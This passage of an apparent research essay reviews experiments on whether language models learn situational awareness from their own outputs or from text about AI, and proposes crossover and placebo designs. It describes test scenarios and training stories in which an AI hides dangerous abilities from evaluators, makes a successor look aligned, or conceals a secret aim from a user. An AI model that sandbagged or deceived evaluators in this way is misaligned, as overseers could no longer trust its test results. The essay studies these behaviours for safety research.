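Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, come nearer to separating author from refresh. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer exam questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and then tested them on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. One arm used SFT on answers by Llama 3.3 70B. A second, "Self-SFT", used answers that the model itself had written before training began. In both, the experimenters kept only correct answers. A third arm used reinforcement learning with GRPO. For the larger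 models, the results with another author's answers and with GRPO were as follows, in percentage points:

| Model and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on new task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
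| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Llama's performance dropped more than Qwen's on every task, even though another Llama model had written the answers. Using answers from a closely related model evidently didn't prevent the larger drop, but Llama and Qwen differ in too many ways for this to be a proper test.

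Self-SFT reduced the damage in some cases but still caused severe forgetting. Chen and colleagues got better results by regenerating the answers during training. In their "Iterative-SFT", the current model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data and is trained on the correct ones. On two Qwen models and two tasks, this roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, with little or no forgetting. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Iterative-SFT ran for as many rounds as it needed while Self-SFT ran for two passes. But extra training would more naturally increase forgetting, so it's hard to see how this difference could explain the result.

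They also ran SFT on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run, and this too reduced forgetting. This arm resembles the tandem design because the model trains on the changing output of another learner that explores. Unlike the passive Atari networks, the SFT model did reasonably well.

The two forgetting studies reach the same conclusion about on-policy data but differ on the mechanism. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence from the starting model didn't predict forgetting, so an experimenter can't assume that two arms with equal divergence have forgotten equally.

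How often the data need refreshing seems to depend on the outcome. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* trains a model on its own short, correct solutions. In a variant with slower refresh, the model writes enough solutions for 50 training steps, trains on them once, and repeats this seven times. On a mathematics benchmark, the normal version of a 7-billion-parameter model soon gave much shorter solutions without losing accuracy. The slower variant shortened its solutions only modestly and became substantially less accurate. Although the paper calls this variant off-policy, the same model wrote all the data, so the comparison tests the effect of refresh, not of training on another author's solutions. It also covers only one model and one benchmark.

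### A case where outside data did better

Self-generated data don't always give better results than other-generated data. In a forum post about work done in spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied a kind of honesty training in which a model gives an answer, is asked whether it lied, and learns to confess if the answer was wrong. In the original method, the wrong answers come from outside the model. The researchers expected the model's own mistakes to be better training data.

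To find those mistakes, they sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each question of a multiple-choice exam and kept the questions it got right 40–80% of the time. One arm trained on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had given, and the other on wrong options it had never chosen. Both arms used the same questions, wording and number of examples (1,188 in one format and 976 in another), so only the source of the wrong answer differed.

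The arm trained on outside answers was far more honest in new situations. In one test, the model was prompted to argue for a given answer and conceal any mistake. The score was how often the model confessed when the answer was wrong minus how often it confessed when the answer was right. The arm trained on outside answers scored 48 points, and the arm trained on the model's own answers scored 5, no better than GPT-4.1 without the training. In a second test, the model acted as a tutor with a secret aim, such as getting the user's email address, and was then questioned about it. The arm trained on outside answers scored close to the maximum, and the other arm scored much lower.

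The model trained on outside answers was more honest but less accurate. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 originally answered correctly, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on GPT-4.1's own answers. (The post gives the untrained model's error rate as essentially zero in one place and 9% in another, so it is unclear how much training on its own answers increased errors.) This loss of accuracy resembles the results of the forgetting studies.

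Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in honesty. The first was that GPT-4.1 believed its own mistakes, so training it to call them lies might teach it little. But training on mistakes that it made in 13% of samples gave nearly the same result as training on mistakes that it made in 65%. The second was that the model had learned only to disown its own answers. But both versions rejected 89% of the wrong answers that the model would never give. When shown their own wrong answers, the version trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% and the other rejected 27%.

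That last difference is the most relevant to self-knowledge, and it favours self-generated data. But it's weak evidence, because the first version had practised exactly this task. A fair score would also count how often each version rejected its own *correct* answers.

The larger result probably reflects willingness to confess. Even the untrained GPT-4.1 readily confessed to wrong answers when no prompt told it to hide mistakes, so it must already have had the necessary knowledge. The source of the training answers therefore changed what the model was willing to say. Differences in what models are willing to say also weaken verbalised evaluation awareness as a measure.

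The study used one model and mostly one random seed. The wrong answers in the two arms also differed in how likely GPT-4.1 was to give them, as well as in their source, because outside answers were defined as ones it never gave.

### Self-knowledge from data that others wrote

None of the arms described so far trained a model to learn about itself. Geiping reviews studies that do train models to report on themselves, and some of them suggest that on-policy data aren't necessary. He cites *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models are aware of the behaviours they have learned. For example, a model trained on examples of risky choices could describe itself as a risk-taker. Researchers, not the model, chose the behaviour in the examples. This self-knowledge goes beyond facts about AI systems learned from text, because it concerns a behaviour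 the model has only just acquired, but it doesn't require feedback from the model's own attempts.

He also cites Guo and colleagues' *Introspective Coupling* (2026), which reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour kept up with changes in that behaviour even though the training labels stayed fixed. This counts against a strict version of the claim that self-knowledge needs constantly updated labels. However, the result may not apply to internal states, for which Geiping avoided out-of-date labels.

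### Geiping's two training stages

Among the experiments described here, Geiping's comes closest to combining on-policy training with a test of situational awareness. He sorts earlier studies by whether the model reports on itself, whether training is on-policy, whether the report concerns an internal state, and whether that state occurs naturally. No study on his list fully meets all four conditions. For instance, models trained on-policy to detect an injected thought do report on their own internal state, but that state is artificial.

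His own models, which answer questions about their internal processing, went through two training stages. In the SFT stage, each example combined a prompt from an existing dataset with a templated question and answer. In the on-policy stage, the model wrote an ordinary reply to a prompt, received a question about a word in the prompt or its reply, and answered in its own words. In both stages, the correct label came from the model's current weights.

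The training worked for some questions. The main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. After both stages, a version trained only on questions about the highest-ranked expert named it correctly 70.5% of the time in free conversation. Guessing would give 3.1%, and a lookup table of the most common answer for each word would give 19.0%. The model could not learn to answer other questions, such as what share of the total weight the leading expert received.

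Four versions of the model, trained on different questions, took a wider set of tests after each stage. The ranges cover all four versions.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After the on-policy stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness Dataset | 42.4 | 39.4–40.3 | 40.7–41.5 |
| Predicting its own answers | 41.3 | 41.2–44.5 | 38.4–39.9 |
| Trivia questions | 68.5 | 32.0–49.8 | 39.0–66.2 |

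Someone who looked only at the change between the stages might take this as support for the feedback hypothesis. The situational awareness score rose during the on-policy stage in every version, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. But it never returned to its starting value, and trivia scores followed the same course, falling steeply during SFT and then rising by 7 to 17 points. The version with the smallest recovery in trivia also had the smallest rise in situational awareness. Knowing trivia has nothing to do with knowing what one is, so the likeliest explanation is that the on-policy stage repaired general damage from SFT. (It also included a penalty for changing the model's ordinary replies, which would help with this.)

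Scores on self-prediction, the test closest to privileged access, instead fell by 1.6 to 4.6 points during the on-policy stage in all four versions and ended below where they had started, whereas the feedback hypothesis predicts a rise. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the changes are small, Geiping doesn't mark any of them as potentially significant, and no other model tried to predict the same answers. The results on noticing injected thoughts were no clearer. The version trained on questions about next-token probabilities reported an injection in 20.6% of trials that had one, but in 34.9% of trials that didn't.

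Comparing these stages can't isolate the effect of who wrote the text, because the on-policy stage continues from the SFT model and also changes the format of the conversations and the position of the questions. But the method could support a matched comparison, because the label always comes from the recipient's own computation, whoever wrote the conversation. An experimenter could train one copy of the SFT model on conversations containing its own replies, and a second copy on the same prompts with a different model's replies. Both copies would get questions about their current internal state, with correct labels. Any difference in situational awareness could then come from the replies but not from out-of-date labels.

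### Breaking the link between action and consequence

The experiments above change who acts. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, instead kept the actions and scrambled their consequences. In his system, a small neural network disables or replaces one or two of its own components at a time and records how its performance changes. It uses these records to train a predictor of the effects of other changes. For example, the predictor might learn that two components are redundant, so that losing either does little harm but losing both does a lot.

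More experience made the predictions better. Over 30 runs, the average error on untested changes fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 as the number of pairs of components tested rose from 4 to 56. This improvement alone wouldn't show that the network was learning from the consequences of particular actions, because a predictor might just learn what sort of consequence is common.

To control for this, Tomaszewski kept the same interventions and consequences but shuffled which consequence went with which intervention. The error on untested changes was 0.0138 with the correct pairing and 0.0740, more than five times as large, with the shuffled pairing. The predictions also helped the network choose how to reorganise itself. Its regret (the shortfall compared with the best available choice, on a normalised scale) was 0.2614 when it used them and 0.3826 when it chose at random.

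The experiment has substantial limits. Acting on a direct memory of earlier interventions worked about as well as acting on the learned predictions. The system didn't reliably discover components that work only in combination, and with a larger image-recognition network it was no more robust than a system that searched directly for repairs. A more serious problem here is that the experiment had no yoked control. An outside program given the same correctly paired records could presumably have learned the same predictor, so the experiment shows that the consequences carried information, but not that the network gained anything by producing them itself.

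The shuffled control would be easy to adapt for language models. A coding agent's training data contain its attempts and the error messages they produced. In one arm, the experimenter could swap error messages between attempts at similar problems, leaving the amount and style of text unchanged. If learning the results of one's own actions creates self-knowledge, most of the gain in self-knowledge should disappear in that arm. The shuffled data would probably also make the model worse at coding, so the experimenter would need to measure general coding ability separately.

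### Putting situational awareness into these designs

Experiments of this sort are feasible. Most of the language models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The exceptions include a 35-billion-parameter model that Geiping trained and GPT-4.1, which outsiders can fine-tune. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models to compare two methods fairly. On-policy training with fresh answers takes a lot of computation but is practical for small models, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that generating new answers once per pass through the data may sometimes be enough.

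What these studies mostly lack is the right outcome. They measure game scores, accuracy, forgetting, length of reasoning and willingness to confess, and only Geiping reports scores on a benchmark of situational awareness. Giving that benchmark to the models from *Retaining by Doing* before and after training would be a cheap start. But the results would be hard to interpret, because forgetting differs so much between the arms. Let G be the situational awareness that an arm gains in training and F the amount that it forgets. The difference between the final scores of the two arms is then

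(G_own − G_other) + (F_other − F_own)

and the feedback hypothesis is a claim about the first bracket only. If both arms gain 2 points, but the arm trained on another model's answers forgets 5 and the other forgets nothing, self-generated data will appear to have a 5-point advantage without any effect of feedback.

Trivia questions like Geiping's would reveal general forgetting, but not exactly how much situational awareness was lost with it. It would be better to test knowledge that neither arm could have had at the start. If training changes which problems a model gets wrong, the experimenter can ask the model about its new pattern of errors. Forgetting an old fact can't explain a failure to learn that pattern.

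Self-generated data may also be at a disadvantage because a model that trains on its own filtered answers changes less from its starting point, so it may have less to learn about itself. An experiment that stops once both arms reach the same accuracy could miss an effect that takes longer to appear, and should test both arms at several points during training.

Another obstacle is that the source of the data may have effects that don't depend on which model is trained on it. When Qwen is trained on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, those answers differ from its own in difficulty and style, and these differences might affect any model in the same way. A crossover design could remove such general differences by training each of two models on both its own data and the other's, but none of the language-model comparisons here used one.

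## Experiments that train with and without text about AI systems

Whereas the feedback hypothesis is tested by changing who writes the training data, an experimenter can test the data-content hypothesis by keeping the training method fixed and changing the text about AI systems in the data. Berglund and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning models on descriptions of invented chatbots. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the pretraining data, so it is the closest template for a test of situational awareness. However, it measured how often a model chooses a misaligned action (roughly, one that its developers wouldn't want) rather than situational awareness.

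### Acting on a description

Suppose a model's training data includes the fact that a certain safety test favours short answers, and the model later takes that test with no reminder in the prompt. To benefit, it has to recall this fact and act on it. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning and study it as a building block of situational awareness.

The experiment used seven invented chatbots, each with a simple task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies with a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on a one-sentence description of each chatbot, with no examples of the chatbots' replies. The test prompt then named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model had to reply as that chatbot without first reasoning in writing.

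GPT-3 at first failed to act on the chatbot descriptions it was trained on. After training on 300 copies of each sentence, it was right at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots doing their own tasks raised accuracy further, but these examples had no effect without the paraphrases. Even the smallest models learned to recite a chatbot's description, but larger models were better at acting on it.

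Combining information from two documents was harder for the models. One set of documents said that the company Latent had released Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt then asked for a reply from "Latent's AI assistant". The best model averaged 9% across the seven tasks, although GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one prompt.

Training text about AI systems also contains contradictions, so a model has to learn which sources are reliable. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, and the rest of the training data matched one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. When the more reliable outlet was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that outlet's version for 92% of new chatbots. In this experiment, the model only had to recall the description, not act on it.

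These results show that text alone can teach a model to behave in a way it has never seen demonstrated. The prompt always said which chatbot to imitate, so the experiments didn't test whether a model can work out that a description applies to itself. In a larger experiment, any added text has to state each fact in many different ways, and it should vary whether the name or the description comes first. After training on a sentence of the form "Smith was the mayor of Icardsville", the models didn't produce the name when asked who the mayor was.

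### Changing the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained it on another 50 billion tokens, adding longer documents, higher-quality text and multiple-choice questions. The four main versions differed in the text about AI in their training data.

The unfiltered version was trained on ordinary web text. For the filtered version, the researchers removed documents using a blocklist. Some terms were enough on their own to remove a document, including the names of AI companies, the names of fictional AIs such as Skynet, and 151 general terms such as "RLHF". Words such as "robot" or "AI" counted only if the document also contained a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. To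 keep the total amount of data the same, the researchers repeated randomly chosen documents from those that remained.

The other two versions were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Several language models wrote these documents, which included news articles, textbook chapters and passages of science fiction. Each was about an AI facing a difficult choice. The AI took the aligned action in the documents used for one version and the misaligned action in those used for the other.

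The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the developers' goals or give it the AI's own values and make it look aligned to evaluators. The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and none for the 1,503 based on a textbook. The figures below are the percentages of misaligned choices made by base models.

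| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned documents only at the end | 74 | 68 |
| Unfiltered, with aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 |
| Unfiltered, with aligned documents only at the end | 1 | 1 |

Random guessing would produce the misaligned action 50% of the time, so guessing could explain the 51% after training on misaligned documents throughout, but not the 74%. The two models given documents only at the end were trained on 500 million tokens of them, in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. They changed more than models trained on eleven times as many document tokens spread over all of training.

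The 14-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models needs some care too, because the unfiltered model was the most likely to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would score 50%. If a model answers by position in a share b of cases, and otherwise chooses the misaligned action at a rate m, its score is

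b/2 + (1 − b)·m

On most prompts, the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, b is 0.2, which would raise a true rate of 31% to about 35%, so position bias probably explains only a few points of the 14-point gap. General ability doesn't explain the gap, since the two models averaged 48% and 49% on seven capability benchmarks after post-training. But each condition had only one training run, and the unfiltered model's pretraining came from an earlier project, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gap.

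All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which reduced the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models to 4 points on the article questions. The benefit of aligned documents lasted better. The model trained on them made misaligned choices 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout was also below the unfiltered one, at 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The effect of a text on a base model therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on the model after post-training.

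### From misaligned choices to situational awareness

A model doesn't need situational awareness to answer these questions. For base models, the prompt begins by saying that the model is an AI, and the question often describes the rest of its situation. One question describes what looks like a trap set by evaluators, adds that the model is fairly confident this is a test, and asks what it will do. The appendices report personality traits, general ability and how well the effects survive further training, but none of these measures self-knowledge.

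The filtered base model's answers to the personality questions were closer to chance. Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned little about how an AI system behaves. Such a gap in its general knowledge of AI would be at least relevant to the factual part of situational awareness.

The appendices also include evidence on whether a model uses the information that it is an AI. After post-training, the researchers tested each model with and without the instruction "You are an AI assistant". The instruction raised the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices from 35% to 41% on the article questions, and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions. The filtered model's rate changed by about 1 percentage point or less. These results would fit if the unfiltered model had learned from its training text what AIs are supposed to be like, and the instruction led it to apply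 this. But the instruction had no effect on the model trained on the most text about misaligned AIs, which that explanation doesn't predict.

A test of situational awareness would have to change the following:

- The questions should address the model as "you" without saying what it is, and should include tasks such as predicting its own answers. These have to be short and easy, because models of this size are weak.
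- The filter should also remove neutral and favourable text about AI. Tice and colleagues deliberately left basic knowledge of AI in the data, and an article about a helpful robot would pass their blocklist if it contained no negative words.
- The post-training data need the same filter as the pretraining data.
- Each condition needs several training runs.
- If the experiment is also to test the feedback hypothesis, it needs an on-policy stage. Tice and colleagues stopped after DPO and left reinforcement learning to later work.

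A rough first test needs no new training, because the models are public. The data-content hypothesis predicts that the filtered model knows least about how companies test AI systems, and that the models trained with aligned or misaligned documents both know more than the unfiltered one, because many of these documents describe testing. In one of the misaligned stories, an AI called Nysa can tell when evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities, and hides hers. If only one of the two models trained with these documents scored higher than the unfiltered one, the amount of text about testing would be a poor explanation for the difference.

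### Four kinds of text about AI

Different kinds of text about AI could teach a model very different things. A technical paper might explain how companies test AI models without indicating that the model being trained is itself an AI. A chatbot transcript shows an assistant saying "I am an AI" but may contain no technical facts. To find out which kinds matter, an experimenter could start from a filtered corpus and add back one kind at a time. Each arm would have a matching placebo arm, which adds the same amount of text about another topic that is new to the model.

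| Text added | What it could teach | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Technical facts about models, such as papers on safety testing | Facts about AI systems and what tests look like | Papers about an invented industrial machine and its inspections |
| Fiction about AI, such as a novel in which a ship's computer deceives the crew | How an AI character might behave | A similar novel about an invented animal |
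| Chatbot transcripts | How to speak as an AI | Conversations with an invented kind of harbour official |
| Descriptions of this very model | Facts about this model in particular | The same descriptions under another model's name |

The placebo is necessary because added text, besides teaching its subject, replaces other text and gives the model practice at learning facts about unfamiliar things. For example, if the filtered model answers 40% of situational awareness questions correctly, a model with added technical papers 46%, and the placebo model 43%, then only 3 of the 6 points gained are due to the subject of the papers.

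Tice and colleagues came close to this design with stories they wrote about an unfamiliar entity. In 28,872 stories, they replaced the name of a virtuous character with a special token that had no other meaning. They added the stories to filtered training data and told the model that it was this entity. The model then made fewer misaligned choices than one trained on unfiltered data. A model trained on the filtered data without the stories would have been a better comparison, since filtering alone had lowered the rate of misaligned choices.

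When the real text describes the model itself, the placebo can be almost identical. Suppose a model is named Corvid, and its SFT data in every arm include the sentence "My name is Corvid." One arm is trained on documents saying that Corvid's developers test it with questions about an imaginary bank. The placebo arm is trained on the same documents with the name Heron in place of Corvid. The experimenter then asks each model what its developers test it on. If only the first model mentions a bank, it must have connected the documents to itself through its name. This is the two-document task on which Berglund's models did poorly, so a small model's failure wouldn't tell us much about larger ones.

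Adding each kind of text separately could miss effects that need two kinds together. For example, a model might apply technical facts to itself only after transcripts have taught it to speak as an AI. One more arm should contain all four kinds, with its own placebo of the same total length. If this arm's gain over its placebo is larger than the sum of the four separate gains, the kinds of text reinforce each other.

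If fiction is the only text about AI in the training data, the model could form confident but false beliefs about itself. In the experiment with two news outlets, GPT-3 could discount the less accurate source because other data contradicted it, but a model trained on no other text about AI would have nothing to check the fiction against. The score should therefore distinguish a model with no beliefs about what it is from one with false beliefs, such as that it is a ship's computer.

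### Matching the volume and timing

Texts of equal length can contain different amounts of information. Tice and colleagues tried adding about 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than their usual synthetic documents did. They suggest that this is because most of the words in stories describe plot and scenery, though the usual documents also resembled the test questions more closely. An experimenter could match the number of statements about AI as well as the number of tokens, or run the fiction arm at two different lengths.

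Conversations raise a different problem, because developers often train only on the assistant's side. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B to show concern for animals. They trained one group of models on documents claiming that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, and another on questions with compassionate answers. The first group scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the second scored 40%. But the first group learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million, because training ignored the user's questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they compared two whole training procedures, not just two forms of text. Researchers comparing technical papers with chatbot transcripts should count only the tokens that the model learns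 to predict.

Since late documents had such large effects on the models of Tice and colleagues, the experimenter could pretrain a single model on filtered text and then train a copy for each arm. This would take far less compute than pretraining every arm, and all arms would start with the same weights. The main risk is that knowledge added late doesn't last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the advantage of their documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instructions. The effect of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues added at the end lasted much better, with misaligned choices at 15% after a full course of SFT and DPO, but they used about a hundred times as many tokens. Testing each arm before and after post-training would show whether the added text had no effect or had one that later training removed.

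### How text about AI gets back in

A filtered corpus will still contain some text about AI. Tice and colleagues wrote their blocklist using 529 documents they had labelled by hand. They aimed to catch all 230 that showed AIs or other intelligent beings in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Success on those documents would overstate how well the list works on new ones, because the researchers used the labelled documents to choose the terms. It would also be weak evidence that the list catches neutral descriptions of AI, which matter more for situational awareness.

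A better check is to read a random sample of the documents the filter kept, but even a large sample can miss a lot of text about AI. If readers found no mention of AI in 10,000 documents, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% interval). The filtered pretraining corpus has 453.5 billion distinct tokens, so if documents are of similar length, it could still contain up to 136 million tokens about AI. That is more than a quarter of the amount that greatly changed the models at the end of training, though text scattered through pretraining would probably have a weaker effect.

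A strict filter has the opposite problem because it also removes text that has nothing to do with AI. The term "transformer" could match an article about the electricity grid. The blocklist removed one podcast transcript in which the host advertised a course on networking and the guest speculated about war with another intelligent species. The filtered model was also trained on some of the remaining documents more than once. Researchers could train a control model with the same number of documents removed about an unrelated subject, such as medieval history, and others repeated in the same way. If the control did as badly as the filtered model on questions about itself, the loss of AI text wouldn't be the reason for the filtered model's poor results.

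A keyword filter can't catch AI-written text that never mentions AI, such as a ChatGPT recipe on a cooking website. If such text stays in, an arm meant to isolate the effect of content will also include the slow feedback loop through the web. Using only web pages from before chatbots became common would remove most of it, but the model would lack more recent knowledge. The synthetic documents are also AI-written, which is another reason to use placebo documents. If the same model writes both sets, any effect of its style should be the same in both.

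Post-training can restore much of what the filter removed. For every arm, Tice and colleagues used SFT data containing 2.15 million conversations, including 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Another 69 examples are labelled "hardcoded". The paper doesn't describe them, but they may be about identity, like some of the prompts for Olmo 3 Think. These data were reasonable for testing whether effects survive ordinary post-training, but in a study of situational awareness they would teach the filtered model to call itself an AI just before the test. Leaving the conversations out isn't enough, because a base model needs some training in answering questions, and almost all ready-made data for this have an AI as the speaker.

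### Models trained only on older text

One way to avoid several of these leaks is to train on text written before language models existed. Pythia, from Šekrst's comparison of data eras, is only a partial solution, because its corpus is newer than the first language models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained only on text from before 1931. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English, according to the model's documentation page, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*.

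This corpus needs no blocklist, because by 1930 nobody had described a language model or published text written by one. It still includes some fiction about artificial beings, since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", appeared in English in 1923. Scans of old books can also include modern introductions. Searching the training data would show how serious these leaks are. When the model came out, Willison (2026) hoped in *Introducing talkie* that the developers would release the data, which are out of copyright in the United States.

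talkie also has a chat version, and its developers found a way to train a model to answer questions without using an AI as the example. They took questions and answers from etiquette manuals, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and poetry collections of the period. They then used online DPO, in which a model typically writes several answers to a prompt and learns to prefer the ones that a judge chose. That makes the chat version something close to an arm with on-policy training and no self-descriptive text.

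However, the judge was a modern language model, which was presumably trained on a lot of text about AI assistants and may favour answers that sound like theirs. It couldn't have taught talkie what a language model is, because each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, but thousands of choices could have reinforced an assistant's manner. Human judges, or a program that checks answers against an encyclopedia, would avoid this.

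Comparing talkie with a modern model wouldn't isolate the effect of text about AI, because talkie's training text also omits computers and everything else since 1930. Asking it whether it is a neural network would only test its vocabulary. But it could predict whether the next number it writes will be even, or which of two letters of condolence it would choose. If its privileged access grew during DPO, text about AI couldn't be necessary for that kind of self-knowledge. Testing for privileged access would require comparing talkie's predictions with those of a second model trained on the same old books, since a modern model might predict talkie badly just because its own writing is so different from talkie's, which resembles a 1920s letter-writing guide.

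## How to match models that differ only in who wrote their data

The obvious control for a model that learns from its own answers is an exact copy that receives the same answers and scores but writes nothing. It doesn't work, because the copy never becomes different from the original. Let θ_t stand for everything that training carries from one step to the next (the weights and the optimiser's running averages), B_t for the batch of answers and rewards at step t, and U for the update rule. Then

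θ_{t+1} = U(θ_t, B_t)

Suppose that an active copy A and a passive copy P start with the same θ_0 and receive the same batches in the same order. If θ_t is the same for both, then so is U(θ_t, B_t), and therefore so is θ_{t+1}. By induction they are identical at every step. Nothing in U depends on who wrote the batch. (The two copies also have to share any random choices in training. Rounding errors on real hardware might make them drift apart, but not in a direction that has anything to do with authorship.)

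The comparison would therefore show no effect even if a model could gain situational awareness only by writing its own answers, because A and P would gain the same amount.

An active animal's brain contains the command to move as well as the sight of the result. The same kind of command makes waving at the security camera informative in Kulveit and colleagues' thought experiment. Standard training gives a language model no comparable record of producing its text. The training program feeds the finished text back through the network and recomputes the activations, and a passive copy computes the same ones.

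In Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem experiments, the active and passive networks differed only because they started with different weights or because one of them stopped learning. In both cases, the data did not match what the learner would have done.

### Authorship as fit

Authorship can therefore matter only through how well the data fits the weights of the recipient (the model that trains on the data). Knowing which model wrote the data does not always show how well it fits. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) teach a model the contents of a document by having it imitate a "teacher", which is the same model with the document in its prompt. Both start with the same weights, but the teacher's answers contain details that the model would be unlikely to write without the document.

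The feedback hypothesis is then that a model gains more situational awareness from data that fit its current weights than from data with the same information that fit less well. Fit includes how probable the wording is under the model, whether the mistakes in the data are ones the model makes, and whether the environment's responses follow actions the model would take.

The same data may not give X and Z the same information, because a model's answers are also evidence about that model. If X's data show X dropping minus signs, X could learn about its own weakness from them, while Z would learn about another model's. A defender of the data-content hypothesis could fairly say that this is just informative content. To check, an experimenter could add an arm in which X trains on the same facts in another author's words, such as a report that X dropped the minus sign in 14 of 20 attempts. If X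 learned as much from the report as from its own attempts, it didn't need to train on those attempts.

### The crossover design

The experiment uses two models, X and Z, with different weights. In the first pair of runs, X answers a set of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and X trains on the scored answers and keeps writing new ones as its weights change. Z trains on the same stream of answers and scores. In the second pair, Z writes the answers and both models train on Z's stream. Each pair therefore has an active learner, which writes the data it trains on, and a yoked control, which trains on the same data but writes none of it.

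Reinforcement learning code often reweights each token to correct for out-of-date data, as Olmo 3's does, and cuts off extreme weights. In the yoked runs, this correction would change training most on the tokens that least fit the model being trained. The experimenter should turn it off in all four runs.

Here are some invented scores on a test of situational awareness:

| | X's data | Z's data |
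|---|---|---|
| Recipient X | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Recipient Z | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The own-author effect is the average advantage that a recipient gets from its own data:

own-author effect = ½ [ (X on X − X on Z) + (Z on Z − Z on X) ]
= ½ [ (0.62 − 0.55) + (0.58 − 0.57) ]
= ½ [ 0.07 + 0.01 ] = 0.04

An experimenter who trained only X would have claimed an effect of 0.07, and one who trained only Z would have claimed 0.01. Both would be wrong, because X's data lead to higher scores on average. Across the two recipients, the mean score is 0.595 with X's data and 0.565 with Z's. This difference of 0.03 is added to the effect when X is trained (0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07) and subtracted from it when Z is trained (0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01). Each bracket compares a recipient only with itself, so it doesn't matter if X is a better learner than Z.

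The design measures the own-author effect as precisely as the average score in one cell. If run-to-run variation has standard deviation s and each cell has n runs, both have a standard error of s/√n, since the standard error of the effect is ½ √(4s²/n).

However, the subtraction assumes that the effects of author and recipient add up, and they may multiply instead. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used 13-by-13 grids of teachers and students to measure how strongly checkpoints of small models pass on a preference for an animal to other checkpoints. The product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, explained about 95–98% of the variation (90–97% on held-out pairs).

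If situational awareness behaved like this, the crossover could show an own-author effect where none exists. Suppose the gain is t·s, where t is how instructive the author's data are and s is how readily the recipient learns. Then the formula gives

½ (t_X − t_Z)(s_X − s_Z)

which is positive whenever the better teacher is also the better student. With t_X = s_X = 3 and t_Z = s_Z = 2, X gains 9 points from its own data and 6 from Z's, while Z gains 4 from its own and 6 from X's. The formula reports 0.5 points, although fit had no effect at all. Taking logarithms of the gains before averaging makes this false effect vanish, because log 9 + log 4 = 2 log 6. That works only if all the gains are positive. With more than two models, the experimenter could instead fit the product form and check whether models trained on their own data do better than it predicts.

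### Choosing the two models

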